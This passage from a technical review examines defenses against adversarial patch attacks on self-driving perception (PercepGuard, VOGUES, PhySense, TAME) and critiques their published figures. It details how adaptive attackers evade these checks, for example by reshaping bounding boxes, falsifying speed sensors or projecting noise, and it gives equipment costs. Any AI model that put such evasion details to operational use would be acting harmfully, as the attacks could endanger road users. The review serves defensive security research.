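A larger patch helps both the unaware and the adaptive attacker change the label, but it helps only the adaptive attacker evade the check, because that attacker also uses the extra pixels to influence the box. In one example, the ego vehicle follows a car at 30 mph. The unaware attack changes the label but leaves the box wide, and PercepGuard detects it. The adaptive attack also narrows the box to a person's proportions. It does not have to move the box, since a pedestrian's box would stay in the same place if the ego vehicle were waiting.

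This suggests that much of the near-perfect detection of unaware attacks comes from the shape of the box. A wide box labelled "person" is suspicious even in a single frame. Man and colleagues tested sequences as short as two frames but did not test single boxes, so their results do not show how much movement adds to shape.

They also measured how much the boxes must change to fool the network, regardless of how the attacker alters the image. Of 181 ten-box sequences, more than 87% needed changes large enough to lower the IoU with the original boxes to 0.5 or less. They consider this a significant change, but it may be less of an obstacle than it sounds. Halving a box's width while keeping its height gives an IoU of exactly 0.5, and a tracker with a minimum IoU of 0.3 would accept that change even if it happened in a single frame.

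Equipment is a more practical obstacle. Man and colleagues estimate that a 60 × 60 patch at a distance of five metres would need a 120-inch outdoor screen costing about $40,000. The screen would be about 2.7 m wide, which is wider than most cars. They estimate that a projector would cost $13,000 for an attack at night and $375,000 for one in daytime. The daytime figure looks too low, because they state that the required brightness rises in proportion to the surrounding light. By that rule, a daytime attack from three metres would need about nine million lumens, over a hundred times the output of the projector they priced. A large printed patch would be much cheaper than a screen, but its pattern could not change from frame to frame as the simulated one does.

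PercepGuard's own designers created all of these adaptive attacks. In 2026, a different attack, on drones that follow a person, cut PercepGuard's detection rate to 2.8%.

### Falsified speed sensors and larger disturbances

The next experiment tested whether the velocities help against an adaptive attacker. It used the simulated video, 60 × 60 patches and the network with ten inputs. Man and colleagues let the attacker falsify the LiDAR's relative velocity reading, the ego vehicle's speed reading or both, perfectly synchronized with the patch.

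| Sensors under attack | Label changed | Detected | Undetected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 88.8% | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Camera and LiDAR | 89.9% | 97.9% | 1.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 90.5% | 85.3% | 13.3% |
| Camera, LiDAR and speed sensor | 90.9% | 72.7% | 24.8% |

Falsifying the LiDAR measurement made little difference, while falsifying the ego speed removed most of the benefit. That fits the earlier reasoning, since the network can recover relative velocity from the boxes but not ego speed. Attacking the speed sensor is also harder, because known methods require a device within a few centimetres of it.

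When all three sensors were under attack, the detection rate was below the 85.7% for boxes alone on BDD100K. An extra input helps only if attackers don't control it. If they do, they can adjust it as well to make the false class look consistent. Man and colleagues consider such a coordinated attack extremely difficult.

They attribute the rise from 85.7% to 99.4% to the added speeds, but the two figures also come from different datasets, the lower from real video with five classes and the higher from simulated video with three. They give no adaptive result for simulated video without the speeds, so the size of the improvement from adding them is unknown. The drop when the speed sensor is falsified is better evidence that ego speed matters, because the other conditions stay the same.

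On BDD100K, the version of PercepGuard that used only boxes had a 5% false alarm rate and detected 85.7% of adaptive attacks with the largest patch. On simulated video, the version with speeds had a false alarm rate of about 8% and detected 99.4% of adaptive attacks. The abstract by Man and colleagues combines the first version's 5% false alarm rate with the second version's 99% detection rate.

Another test removed the limit on patch size by simulating a projector powerful enough to alter more than half of the image, everything except the sky. On BDD100K, without speeds, the detection rate fell to 42.4%. The attacker still changed the label about as often as with a 60 × 60 patch (88.1%), because pixels away from the car hardly affect its label. But altering the surroundings let the attacker shift the box as well as reshape it. On the simulated video, with both speeds available and untampered,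 the detection rate was 96.9%. As before, the dataset and the inputs both changed, so the difference can't be attributed to the speeds alone.

The published attack success rates for this test don't match the formula used to calculate them. Man and colleagues report 62.7% for BDD100K, but their formula gives 88.08% × (1 − 0.4235), or about 51%. For the simulated video, they report 1.9%, but the formula gives 2.8%. The error could be in the success rates or in the detection rates used to calculate them. If 62.7% is correct, PercepGuard detected only 29% of the attacks on BDD100K. Either way, at least half of the attempts on BDD100K succeeded undetected.

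### Road tests with a screen and a projector

To test on real vehicles, Man and colleagues mounted a 40-inch screen on the back of a pickup truck and followed it in a car with a dashcam. In other runs, a projector on the following car's dashboard projected the pattern onto the truck. They drove in a campus parking garage by day and night, but on a campus street only at night, because sunlight was too bright for the screen and the projector. They had trained the network on simulated video, and they took the following car's speed from the dashcam's GPS. They counted an attack as effective if it produced the wrong label in three consecutive frames.

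PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks, or 96%. If the attacks were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 85% to 99%. All 45 attacks involved the same truck and a few locations, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Both misses came from ordinary photographs of people shown on the screen while both vehicles were moving at 2 mph, which the network accepted as walking pace. Man and colleagues argue that a human driver would have time to react at such speeds. A driverless car would still stop unnecessarily, though a false stop at 2 mph is unlikely to cause a serious crash.

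The detector often recognized both the truck and the person shown on its screen, so these runs were more like adding a false object than misclassifying a real one. Pictures of stop signs changed the detector's output less often than pictures of people, perhaps because the sign had no pole. PercepGuard detected every stop-sign picture that did change the output, because a stop sign should not move along the road.

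PercepGuard also detected all the optimized patches, including the adaptive ones. The adaptive patches produced the wrong label in 45.5% of attempts with the screen and 20% with the projector. On the road, they made the boxes jump around instead of reshaping them smoothly, so the tracks looked less like a person's.

This is encouraging, but the screen corresponded to a 20 × 20 patch, the size at which PercepGuard had already detected 98.7% of adaptive attacks in simulation. The road experiments did not test the larger sizes. The street's speed limit was at most 25 mph, so they did not cover the 40 mph case. Man and colleagues give no false alarm rate for these drives.

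### Checks that use a single frame

Man and colleagues compared PercepGuard with two earlier defenses, NIC and SCEME, which examine one frame at a time.

*NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) checks the activity inside an image classifier. It learns from unaltered images what activity is usual in each layer of the network and how activity in one layer leads to activity in the next, then raises an alarm when an image produces an unusual pattern. It detected over 90% of examples from 11 kinds of attack. Its false alarm rate was under 4% per image in most tests and under 15% on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs.

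*Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) introduced SCEME, which checks whether an object fits its surroundings. A stop sign, unlike a speed limit sign, usually appears near a stop line or a crossing. SCEME uses one network to relate each region of an image to the other regions and to the whole scene. For each class, a separate network learns to compress and reconstruct the resulting description. If a stop sign is labeled "speed limit", the network for speed limit signs reconstructs its description badly, and the large error raises an alarm. In most tests on still photographs, SCEME scored above 0.95 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of attacks from benign cases and 0.5 means chance.

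To compare these with PercepGuard, Man and colleagues combined the single-frame results over each track, using either the share of suspicious frames or the longest run of them. PercepGuard did better than NIC in every test. NIC could not detect real photographs placed over an object, because a genuine picture of a person produces normal activity in the network. However, the comparison puts NIC at a disadvantage because NIC is designed for image classifiers. Man and colleagues had to crop each object out of the video to use it, and the attacks targeted an object detector.

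The comparison with SCEME is fairer. SCEME needs a detector that first proposes regions, which YOLOv3 does not do, so the PercepGuard paper tested both defenses on the Faster R-CNN detector. PercepGuard detected 98% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 5% per track, and SCEME had a worse trade-off between the two rates. SCEME's results also varied with the number of objects in the scene, while PercepGuard's stayed about the same. Neither defense faced an adaptive attacker in this comparison.

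Several frames can help to check an object's label. In a single frame, a "person" in the middle of the road could be a pedestrian crossing in front of a waiting car or a mislabelled vehicle ahead. Over about a second, the pedestrian moves across the image, while the vehicle ahead stays in the middle even though the ego vehicle is moving.

A detector can also combine the two kinds of evidence. Man and colleagues fed SCEME's descriptions of an object over five frames into a larger recurrent network, which detected 98% of 200 attacked sequences with a 3% false alarm rate. Those descriptions come from the image, though, so an attacker's pixel changes can affect them more directly than they affect the boxes.

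### Classes that move alike and hijacked tracks

PercepGuard can detect a false label only if the true and false classes differ in their bounding boxes or movement. Man and colleagues tested at most five classes and argue that broad groups are enough for safety, because cars, buses and trucks behave similarly and pose similar dangers. Yu and colleagues make the same point about their own system, which mostly confused cars with trucks.

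The argument does not work for traffic signs. Stop signs and speed limit signs both stand still beside the road, and the simulated dataset put all signs into one class. If a sticker makes the detector classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the track gives almost no evidence of the error, although it could send a car through a junction without stopping. SCEME is more likely to detect the error because the stop line and the crossing are still in the image.

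What counts as normal movement also depends on where the training video came from. Man and colleagues advise against training on American video and deploying the system in Britain, where traffic drives on the left and the nearer pedestrians would appear on the other side of the image. They expect some additional training on local video to be enough to adapt it.

PercepGuard also cannot detect a hidden object, which has no track. For that case, Man and colleagues suggest comparing the camera with LiDAR.

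Man and colleagues were more hopeful about detecting tracker hijacking. A patch has to move with the object it is attached to, so they thought an attacker would struggle to keep a false track consistent. Ma (2025) tested this with ControlLoc, a hijacking attack that uses a patch on a screen and also works outdoors. On BDD100K video, with four combinations of detector and tracker, the hijacked tracks passed PercepGuard 98.8% of the time. The alarm rate was therefore 1.2%, lower than the 5% that Man and colleagues measured on benign tracks, so an alarm in this test was not evidence of hijacking.

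PercepGuard can miss a hijacking because it checks whether an object's trajectory fits its class. In a hijacking, the label is correct, and the false track can look like an ordinary lane change, as Muller and colleagues note. Detecting the attack requires evidence of where the car really is, and their system, VOGUES, checks the visible parts of the object for this evidence.

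## VOGUES and the check of tracked boxes against body parts

When an attacker hijacks a car's track so that the car seems to change lanes, its wheels, bumper and licence plate are still visible in its real lane. VOGUES uses a second set of neural networks to find these parts, and raises an alarm if they don't line up with the tracked boxes. Muller and colleagues presented it in 2024 as the first practical way to detect attacks that hijack or suppress tracking.

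### Finding the parts

VOGUES works on the same images as the detector and tracker, in five steps:

1. A network finds each object and crops the image tightly around it. Pedestrians have their own network for this, because they are often far away or in crowds.
2. A *pose estimation* network, which locates named points on a body, marks the visible parts in each crop. On a person these include the head, limbs and torso. On a vehicle there are up to 20 points, such as the wheels and the ends of the bumper. The network returns no point for a part it cannot see.
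3. VOGUES removes duplicates, follows the points from frame to frame to smooth out errors, and groups them into one part set per object.
4. It draws a box around each part set and tries to pair these boxes with the tracked ones.
5. If every box has a partner, a recurrent network tests whether the parts move naturally over time.

Muller and colleagues chose pose estimation because it relies on different image features than the detector and tracker do. Noise that moves a tracked box is therefore less likely to move the body parts with it. Networks that outline objects pixel by pixel would give more detail, but most run at under 10 frames per second.

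The motion test in step 5 is meant to catch attackers who also move the detected body parts. Some points, such as the head and neck, are harder to manipulate than others, so a falsified pose tends to have stretched or missing limbs. The test uses a network trained on about 13,000 videos of human actions and 606 driving videos. The network predicts the next set of body parts from earlier sets and scores how well the observed set fits, from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 raises an alarm.

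### Matching two cars

For each class, VOGUES first compares the number of boxes with the number of part sets. If they differ, as with two boxes labelled "car" and three sets of car parts, it raises an alarm immediately. If they match, it links each box to every part set that overlaps it with an IoU of at least 0.5. It then looks for a pairing that uses each box and each part set exactly once.

For example, two cars, A and B, might each have a tracked box of 100 × 80 pixels. The points on a car's parts lie slightly inside its outline, so the box around them is smaller, say 92 × 74 pixels. This box lies wholly within the tracked box, so their IoU is 6,808/8,000, or 0.85. The attacker then moves B's track 200 pixels to the side, away from A.

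| | Parts of A | Parts of B |
|---|---|---|
| Box A | 0.85 | 0 |
| Box B, no attack | 0 | 0.85 |
| Box B, hijacked | 0 | 0 |

There are still two boxes and two part sets, but only A has a partner, so VOGUES raises an alarm.

Other attacks leave different mismatches. Hiding an object or suppressing its track leaves parts without a box. Labelling a car "person" leaves a person's box without a person's parts, and a car's parts without a car's box. An attacker who hijacks a pedestrian's track could supply parts for the false position by projecting a picture of a pedestrian there, but the real pedestrian's parts would still have no box. VOGUES cannot detect an invented object that looks realistic, because a good picture of a pedestrian also has a head and limbs.

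The IoU threshold also determines how far a track can move unnoticed. In the example, B's box can shift by 30 pixels, or about half a metre for a car 1.8 m wide, before the IoU falls below 0.5. The slow drift from the Kalman-filter example, with false detections 0.15 m from each prediction, exceeds this limit on the sixth frame. The gate and the acceleration limit allow the same drift to move the track 4 m.

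Stretching a box gives the attacker more room. Muller and colleagues describe an attack that widens a parked car's box until it blocks the road. They use IoU because a rule that only required the parts to lie inside the box would accept the widened box. But at an IoU threshold of 0.5, the box in the example could still grow from 100 to 170 pixels wide, adding about 1.3 m on the side facing the road. Their digital hijacking experiments moved every track by 200 pixels, so the results don't show what happens near these limits.

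### Detection of unaware attacks

Muller and colleagues tested VOGUES with the YOLOv3 detector and DaSiamRPN, a tracker that searches for its target by appearance instead of using a Kalman filter. For the physical hijackings, they used a projector attack from *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2022) that was developed against this kind of tracker. The table gives attack detection rates, counting only attacks that had fooled the detector or tracker.

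| Attack | Pedestrians, digital | Vehicles, digital | Pedestrians, physical | Vehicles, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker hijacking | 99.49% | 100% | 100% (16 videos) | 90.9% (33 videos) |
| Misclassification | 99.49% | 100% | 100% (16 videos) | 91.67% (36 videos) |
| Suppression of tracking | 99.49% | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hiding | 99.49% | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |

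The digital samples were 197 driving videos and 19,562 still images of people. The researchers had removed samples so noisy that the detector or tracker failed on them anyway, so the rates apply to fairly good conditions. Still images have no earlier frames, so the pedestrian figure doesn't test the motion check. It mostly measures how often the pose network finds a person.

The identical rates across attacks are odd. Muller and colleagues report that the same samples defeated VOGUES under all four attacks, and infer that unaware attacks leave the pose network undisturbed. But the rates should differ under the matching rule, because if the pose network misses a pedestrian, a hijacked box has no match and still raises an alarm, whereas a suppressed track leaves nothing to compare. The experiment may have used a simpler test for detection than the full rule.

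In the physical tests, the projector stood on the dashboard of the following car or behind a security camera. The road tests of misclassification used a screen on the vehicle ahead, as in the PercepGuard tests. VOGUES detected 95 of the 101 attacks. The six it missed all involved vehicles, typically distant ones in the dark. It detected the attacks in all 16 pedestrian videos in each group, but that result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 79%.

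The average detection rate of 96.78% in the abstract is the unweighted mean of 99.49% for digital attacks and 94.06% for physical ones, so the 101 physical videos count as much as the almost 20,000 digital samples.

Three older defenses, including PercepGuard and SCEME, detected none of the hijacking or suppression attacks in the same researchers' comparison. VOGUES had a smaller advantage against misclassification attacks. When the attack turned stop signs into pedestrians, VOGUES detected 98.48% of attacks, PercepGuard 99% and SCEME 81.67%.

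VOGUES ran at 23 frames per second on a laptop with a modest graphics card. The published times for its stages add up to 0.071 seconds per frame, which would allow only 14 frames per second if the stages ran one after another, so some of them presumably overlap.

### False alarms from occlusion and crowds

Muller and colleagues ran VOGUES on 1,600 driving and 1,442 surveillance samples without attacks. They report per-sample false alarm rates of 1.78% for driving, 2.98% for surveillance and 3.29% overall. These figures can't all be right, because the overall rate must lie between the other two.

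The published driving rate of 1.78% is probably wrong, and the correct rate is probably 3.56%. The overall rate of 3.29% means 100 alarms in 3,042 samples, and the surveillance rate of 2.98% accounts for 43 of them. The other 57 are 3.56% of the 1,600 driving samples, which is twice the published figure. No whole number of alarms in 1,600 samples gives 1.78%.

If each driving sample was a full 40-second clip, the driving rate equals one false alarm every 19 minutes. The surveillance rate is harder to interpret because it comes from still images. A camera checked at 23 frames per second produces over 80,000 images an hour, so a 2.98% rate would mean about 2,500 false alarms. Many would be repeats of the same few errors, and following the points over time should remove some, but only a test on continuous video could show how many remain.

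Errors in the detector and tracker caused 8% of the false alarms. In some of these, motion blur made the detector miss an object whose parts the pose network still found. The other false alarms came from the part-finding stages. For example, these stages returned two sets of parts for one object in uneven light or behind an obstruction.

Occlusion can cause a mismatch in two ways. If a parked van hides most of a pedestrian, the detector may still return a box while the pose network finds no usable parts, so the counts differ. Or both may find the pedestrian but produce different outlines. If the van hides everything below the chest and the detector estimates the full height, the box around the visible parts covers less than half of the tracked box, so the IoU is below 0.5.

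False alarms are more likely in crowds because one unmatched object is enough to raise an alarm. If each object independently had a 1% chance of a mismatch, a scene with 20 objects would raise a false alarm 18% of the time. On 782 sports samples, VOGUES had a false alarm rate of 20.2%. The detector often put one box around a blurred group of spectators in which the pose network found several people. Contorted poses were also a problem. Muller and colleagues argue that driving and surveillance cameras don't blur crowds in this way because they usually have a fixed focus. That would remove one cause of false alarms, but people on a busy pavement still block one another from view.

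Following the parts over time and adding other class-specific processing reduced the overall false alarm rate from 4.1% to 3.29%, but also lowered the detection rate for physical attacks from 95.05% to 94.06%, a difference of one video.

The published algorithm raises its alarm as soon as the counts differ, before it pairs anything, so the planning software gets no information about which object is in doubt. Running the matching anyway and reporting whatever is left unmatched would fix this, and matching takes only half a millisecond.

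### Adaptive attacks with unlimited noise

The adaptive attacker has to move or remove both the tracked box and the parts. Muller and colleagues had the attacker search for the noise δ that minimizes

‖δ‖ + c × (attack loss + pose gap)

The attack loss measures how far the noise is from achieving the original goal, such as moving the track. The pose gap is the total distance between the points the pose network finds and the points the attacker wants it to find. For hijacking, the target was the real pose shifted sideways, and for suppression it was no pose. The constant c sets how much weight these aims get relative to keeping the noise weak.

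The attack always succeeded when the attacker could change every pixel without limit, so the researchers measured how much noise it needed. They report that, compared with an attack not designed to evade VOGUES, it needed 21.9% more noise when VOGUES ran without its motion test and 49.9% more with the test.

The second figure, 49.9%, appears to be the size of the change itself rather than an increase over the unaware attack. They also report that the average pixel changed by 127.27 ± 8.43 on a scale of 255, and these numbers are 49.9% and 3.3% of 255. If the 21.9% is on the same scale, the motion test more than doubles the noise an attacker needs. The darkest sample needed the least noise, about 33%.

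Muller and colleagues write in the abstract that adaptive attacks need perturbations 30 times stronger than earlier attacks on trackers, but the paper never derives this number. An increase of 49.9% would be a factor of 1.5. The 2022 projector attack changed the average pixel by less than 15 out of 255 in digital tests, and a change of 127 is at least 8.5 times that. Projector brightness does give a ratio of 30, because the paper estimates that an adaptive attack at night needs 9,000 lumens and the projector in the tests produces about 300. The figure may come from this ratio, but the paper does not reconcile it with the measured noise.

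A further test limited the noise to surfaces a projector could reach, which excluded areas such as the sky. Across 40 simulated driving videos, the attack's success rate fell by 15 percentage points because VOGUES detected 10% of the attacks and another 5% failed to achieve their goal. The other 85% succeeded undetected, though the simulated projector still had unlimited brightness.

### What the borrowed theorem assumes

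Muller and colleagues use a theorem from *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) to argue that VOGUES is more robust than a tracker alone. That paper adds helper models to a road-sign classifier, such as one that looks for an octagon when the classifier reports a stop sign. The theorem gives a condition under which the combination is more accurate than the classifier alone. In VOGUES, the tracking system takes the classifier's place, and the pose network and the motion test are the helpers.

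The theorem assumes that, given the true answer, the models err independently of one another, even under attack. An adaptive attacker violates this assumption by design, because one noise pattern has to fool the tracker, the pose network and the motion test together. The theorem also assumes that the main model errs equally often whichever answer is correct.

Even if these assumptions held, the condition would be out of reach. With one helper of each kind it is

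½ × (a − ½ + t − f) > √(2 ln(1/(1 − m)))

Here m is the tracker's accuracy over benign and attacked inputs together, and a is its accuracy on one of those groups. The condition must hold for each group. t is the rate at which one helper correctly supports the true answer, and f is the rate at which the other wrongly opposes it. If both helpers are perfect, t is 1 and f is 0, so the left side is at most 0.75. For a tracker that is right on 90% of all inputs, the right side is 2.15.

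With perfect helpers, the condition can hold only if the tracker alone is right on less than about 4% of inputs, which would make it useless. A tracker with 90% accuracy would need at least ten helpers of each kind. The VOGUES paper uses this simplified version of the condition, and Gürel and colleagues note that their full proof gives a somewhat tighter bound. Muller and colleagues state that VOGUES satisfies the condition but give no values for the terms.

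The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so VOGUES can fail it and still be a good defense, but the evidence for that has to come from the experiments. The theorem also concerns accuracy and has no term for noise strength, so it can't show that an adaptive attacker needs stronger noise.

### Projector brightness and the physical tests

For the physical adaptive tests, Muller and colleagues collected 43 videos of hijacking and 43 of misclassification. VOGUES detected every attack that had fooled the detector or tracker. In one example, the projected noise hid a pedestrian's neck and much of the torso from the pose network, but VOGUES still found the mismatch from the remaining points.

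This result seems to be due mainly to the projector's limited brightness. The simulated attacker, who was also restricted to reachable surfaces but had unlimited brightness, succeeded 85% of the time. VOGUES also detected the adaptive physical attacks more often than the unaware ones, 100% against 94%. An attacker who knows of a defense can always fall back on the unaware attack and should never do worse, so the adaptive noise was probably too weak to work when it reached the camera. Ambient light had already caused half of the 2022 attack's failures in road and surveillance tests with noise prepared in advance, even though that attack needed far less contrast.

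The logic of the check still matters, because it is the reason the attacker needs so much contrast. Muller and colleagues give the same projector prices as the PercepGuard paper, based on a simple rule:

lumens needed ∝ contrast × surrounding light × distance²

Their projector reached a tenth of full contrast from 2 m away, in surroundings lit at 30 lux. By the rule, the 9,000-lumen projector priced at $13,000 would reach full contrast from roughly 3.5 m. An attack at night would therefore be expensive but feasible for a determined attacker. A daytime attack looks impractical because it would need millions of lumens by the same rule, as it did for PercepGuard.

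The noise is easy to see, but this is a weaker obstacle. Muller and colleagues cite a user study in which almost 98% of participants could see much smaller changes, and suggest that a passenger might take over the car or a passer-by call the police. Neither is likely when the car is empty at night or the door is unattended.

These lighting limits do not apply to a printed pattern, which reflects daylight instead of competing with it. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) designed such a pattern for an umbrella, and it reduced the alarm rate of a rebuilt VOGUES to 52.4%.

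## PhySense and TAME, which correct the label

PercepGuard and VOGUES can flag a suspect label but don't offer a better one. Two other systems propose a replacement. PhySense, by Yu and colleagues, infers a second label from an object's size, texture, behavior and interactions with other objects. *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception*, by Liu, Nie and colleagues (2026), describes a defense based on trajectory–appearance mutual exclusion (TAME) energy. When appearance and motion disagree strongly enough, TAME replaces the appearance-based label with the motion-based one.

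### Four kinds of evidence in PhySense

PhySense first uses a neural network to estimate a 3D box for each object from the camera image. It computes the object's velocity and acceleration from the movement of this box, then gathers four kinds of evidence:

- **Size:** From a labelled dataset, PhySense knows how often each class has a given length, width and height. Bayes' rule turns the measured dimensions into class probabilities.
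- **Texture:** PhySense samples eight small regions of the object and records how the brightness of each pixel compares with its neighbours. A classifier then estimates the class, since metal and cloth give different patterns.
- **Behavior:** A recurrent network recognizes types of movement, such as a vehicle turning left. Yu and colleagues labelled 13,857 examples to train it. Fixed rules remove any behavior that the measured speed or position makes impossible.
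- **Interactions:** If two objects are about to reach the same point at the same time, or are very close together, PhySense assumes that they are interacting. Rules then identify one of 25 types of interaction, such as a vehicle yielding to a cyclist.

Interactions are useful because a false label does not change how other road users respond. The driver behind a car still keeps a distance from it, even if an attacker has made the detector label the car "person".

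PhySense combines the evidence in a *conditional random field*, a graph with a node for each object and an edge for each interaction. Any assignment of labels to the objects gets a score:

score = Σ over objects (size + texture + w₁ × behavior) + Σ over interacting pairs w₂

"Size", "texture" and "behavior" stand for the probabilities that each kind of evidence gives to the assigned label. The weights are learned; w₁ depends on the class and w₂ on the pair of classes. PhySense looks for the assignment with the highest score, so it labels all the objects in a scene together. To save time, it keeps an object's label if it and the detector agreed on that label in earlier frames.

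### How well PhySense detects and corrects attacks

Yu and colleagues simulated patches on objects in two datasets of recorded drives, nuScenes and KITTI, and in video from the Carla simulator. They counted only objects that the detector had labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly during it. These results are for large patches, but smaller ones gave similar figures.

| Dataset | Attacks detected | Labels corrected | False alarms per object sequence | Time per input |
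|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 99.65% | 98.34% | 5.14% | 41 ms |
| KITTI | 100% | 99.99% | 0% | 28 ms |
| Carla | 99.88% | 98.86% | 5.05% | 37 ms |

On the same data, PercepGuard's class matched the true one for only 72.7% of attacked objects.

The paper's false negative rate for nuScenes, 5.43%, doesn't fit its other nuScenes figures. The paper defines this rate as the share of objects that both the detector and PhySense mislabelled, which can't be more than 1.66% if PhySense corrected 98.34% of the labels.

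The stages of PhySense would take 70 ms if run one after another, and texture analysis accounts for half of that. Running them in parallel reduced the average to 37 ms. In a simulated drive, this delay shifted the car's path by less than 3 cm on average along each axis.

Yu and colleagues also drove a Tesla behind cars carrying printed patches, screens and projected patterns. In these tests, PhySense corrected slightly fewer labels than it did on the datasets because passing traffic sometimes hid the target. Screens and projectors often failed to fool the detector in daylight, so the researchers ran those tests in the dark.

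PhySense corrected 98.3% of labels with all its evidence. Retraining it with one kind of evidence removed at a time lowered that share to 70.2% without size, 83.3% without behavior, 87.0% without texture and 88.6% without interactions. PhySense therefore relies more on how big an object is than on how it moves.

For the adaptive tests, Yu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies patterns and keeps the best ones, because parts of PhySense give an attacker no gradient to follow. When the algorithm targeted texture and behavior, 12% of the patterns got past PhySense at least once, compared with 7% when it used only the final output. A third attack tried to exploit the labels carried over from earlier frames and never succeeded. None of the attacks aimed specifically at size, although PhySense estimates size from the same camera image that the attacker alters. Yu and colleagues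 acknowledge that an attacker with more computing time could do better, and they have published their code, so other groups can test this.

### TAME's nine-number motion state

TAME replaces PhySense's separate components with one trained network. It reuses visual features that the detector has already computed, which saves time but requires access to the detector's internal layers. It describes the object's motion in each frame with nine numbers:

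s = (x, y, l, w, h, vₓ, vᵧ, aₓ, aᵧ)

These are the position on the ground, the length, width and height of the 3D box, and the velocity and acceleration along each axis. If p is the position along one axis and f the number of frames per second, then

v = f(pₜ − pₜ₋₁)

a = f²(pₜ − 2pₜ₋₁ + pₜ₋₂)

Unlike a Kalman filter, these formulas do no smoothing, so small jitter has a large effect on the state. At ten frames per second, one box misplaced by 0.1 m adds false accelerations of 10, −20 and 10 m/s² in successive frames.

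To separate smooth motion from jitter, TAME converts the state into two sets of waves:

γ = (cos 2πMs, sin 2πMs)

One set uses small multipliers M and the other uses much larger ones. For example, if the multiplier for position is 0.05 in the first set and 5 in the second, a shift of 0.1 m changes the angle by 1.8° in the first and 180° in the second, so only the second set responds strongly to small shifts.

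Liu and colleagues call the two sets low-frequency and high-frequency motion, but each set depends on a single frame's state, not on a filter over time. Ordinary driving changes the high-frequency set too, so the later layers, which compare frames, have to learn which changes are jitter.

The network then uses each set to look up related visual features. If the two sets retrieve different features, the network feeds the difference back into its visual processing. Finally, one classifier estimates the class from appearance and another from motion. Like PercepGuard, the motion classifier also takes the box's dimensions as input, so it uses shape as well as movement.

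### The energy and the threshold

Let A be the probability that the appearance classifier gives to a class, and B the probability from the motion classifier. The TAME energy is

E = Σ B ln(B/A) + Σ A ln(A/B) = Σ (B − A) ln(B/A)

where the sums run over the classes. Each of the first two sums is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Adding both makes the energy symmetric, so swapping A and B leaves it unchanged.

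Here is an example with three classes and invented probabilities:

| | Car | Pedestrian | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Appearance, no attack | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Appearance, under attack | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

Without the attack, the three terms are 0.012, 0.042 and 0.028, so E is about 0.08. Under attack they are 1.456, 1.429 and 0.014, and E is about 2.90.

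TAME keeps the appearance label at or below its threshold of 0.2 and uses the most probable class according to motion above it. The final label is "car" in both cases here, although under attack the network classifies the object as a pedestrian from its appearance.

The energy also responds to differences in confidence. With two classes, if the appearance classifier gives "car" 99% and the motion classifier gives it 80%, E is 0.61. TAME would treat this as an attack, although both classifiers chose "car" and the label would stay the same.

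During training, Liu and colleagues pushed the energy towards zero on clean video and above 0.9 on attacked video. In their example plots, the energy stays near 0.05 for unattacked objects and reaches 0.6 to 0.9 for attacked ones. When a car brakes sharply, its energy briefly reaches or slightly exceeds the threshold.

### TAME's results against simulated attacks

All the attacks on TAME were simulated. Liu and colleagues drew patches 60 to 100 pixels wide onto recorded video and turned them with the object. They used three existing methods. RP2 makes patterns for printing, CAPatch was designed to fool image-captioning systems, and SLAP imitates a projector. The main comparison uses large RP2 patches on nuScenes:

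| | PhySense, as re-run by Liu and colleagues | TAME |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| Labels corrected | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| False alarms per benign sample | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Time | 42 ms | 19 ms |

TAME corrected more labels than a re-run of PhySense in 25 of 27 combinations of attack, patch size and dataset. But Yu and colleagues had reported 98.3% for PhySense on nuScenes, higher than TAME's 92.1%. The two groups used different detectors and patches, so it is unclear which system corrects labels better. TAME's speed advantage is more convincing, because PhySense took about as long in the re-run as Yu and colleagues had measured.

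The false alarm rates are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues chose the threshold to keep the rate below 5%, but it exceeded 5% in 11 of the 27 combinations. Rates ranged from 1.5% for large RP2 patches on KITTI to 12.5% for small SLAP patterns on BDD100K. A rate measured on benign samples should not depend on which patch the attacker puts on other samples. The paper doesn't explain the variation, but perhaps the "benign" samples included unaltered objects in attacked scenes, or the researchers recalibrated the system between tests.

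The unit of the 4.1% false alarm rate is also uncertain, because the paper describes the 21,763 nuScenes samples as clips in one place and as frames in another. At ten frames per second, a rate of 4.1% per frame would mean a false alarm about every 2.4 seconds for each object, which is far worse than 4.1% per clip.

Liu and colleagues trained TAME with the YOLOv8 detector, then attached it to Faster R-CNN and CenterNet without retraining. With these two detectors, TAME corrected 71.3% to 81.6% of labels, compared with 85.2% to 96.0% with YOLOv8 under the same attacks. False alarm rates rose to between 7.1% and 12.8%. The researchers call the drop in correction rates small, but on BDD100K with RP2 patches it was about 14 to 15 percentage points. They also don't explain how a network trained on one detector's internal features can work with another's.

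### Jitter as evidence of an attack

An attack rarely works equally well in every frame, so the bounding boxes tend to jump around. Man and colleagues saw this in their road tests, and Xie and colleagues attribute VOGUES's alarms on their umbrella attack to the attack's imperfect performance across frames. TAME is designed to use this jitter, which a tracker would smooth away, as evidence of an attack.

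Removing either set of waves made TAME worse on nuScenes with RP2 patches:

| Version | Attacks detected | False alarm rate per benign sample | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TAME | 93.5% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Without the jitter set | 78.5% | 23.0% | 11.0% |
| Without the smooth set | 81.8% | 21.5% | 13.2% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that jitter mainly helps to catch attacks and smooth motion mainly prevents false alarms. Their figures slightly suggest the opposite, because removing the jitter set caused more false alarms and removing the smooth set caused more misses. Both sets seem useful, but the experiment doesn't support separate roles for them. If the threshold stayed at 0.2 for every version, it may no longer have suited the network, which could also explain part of the loss.

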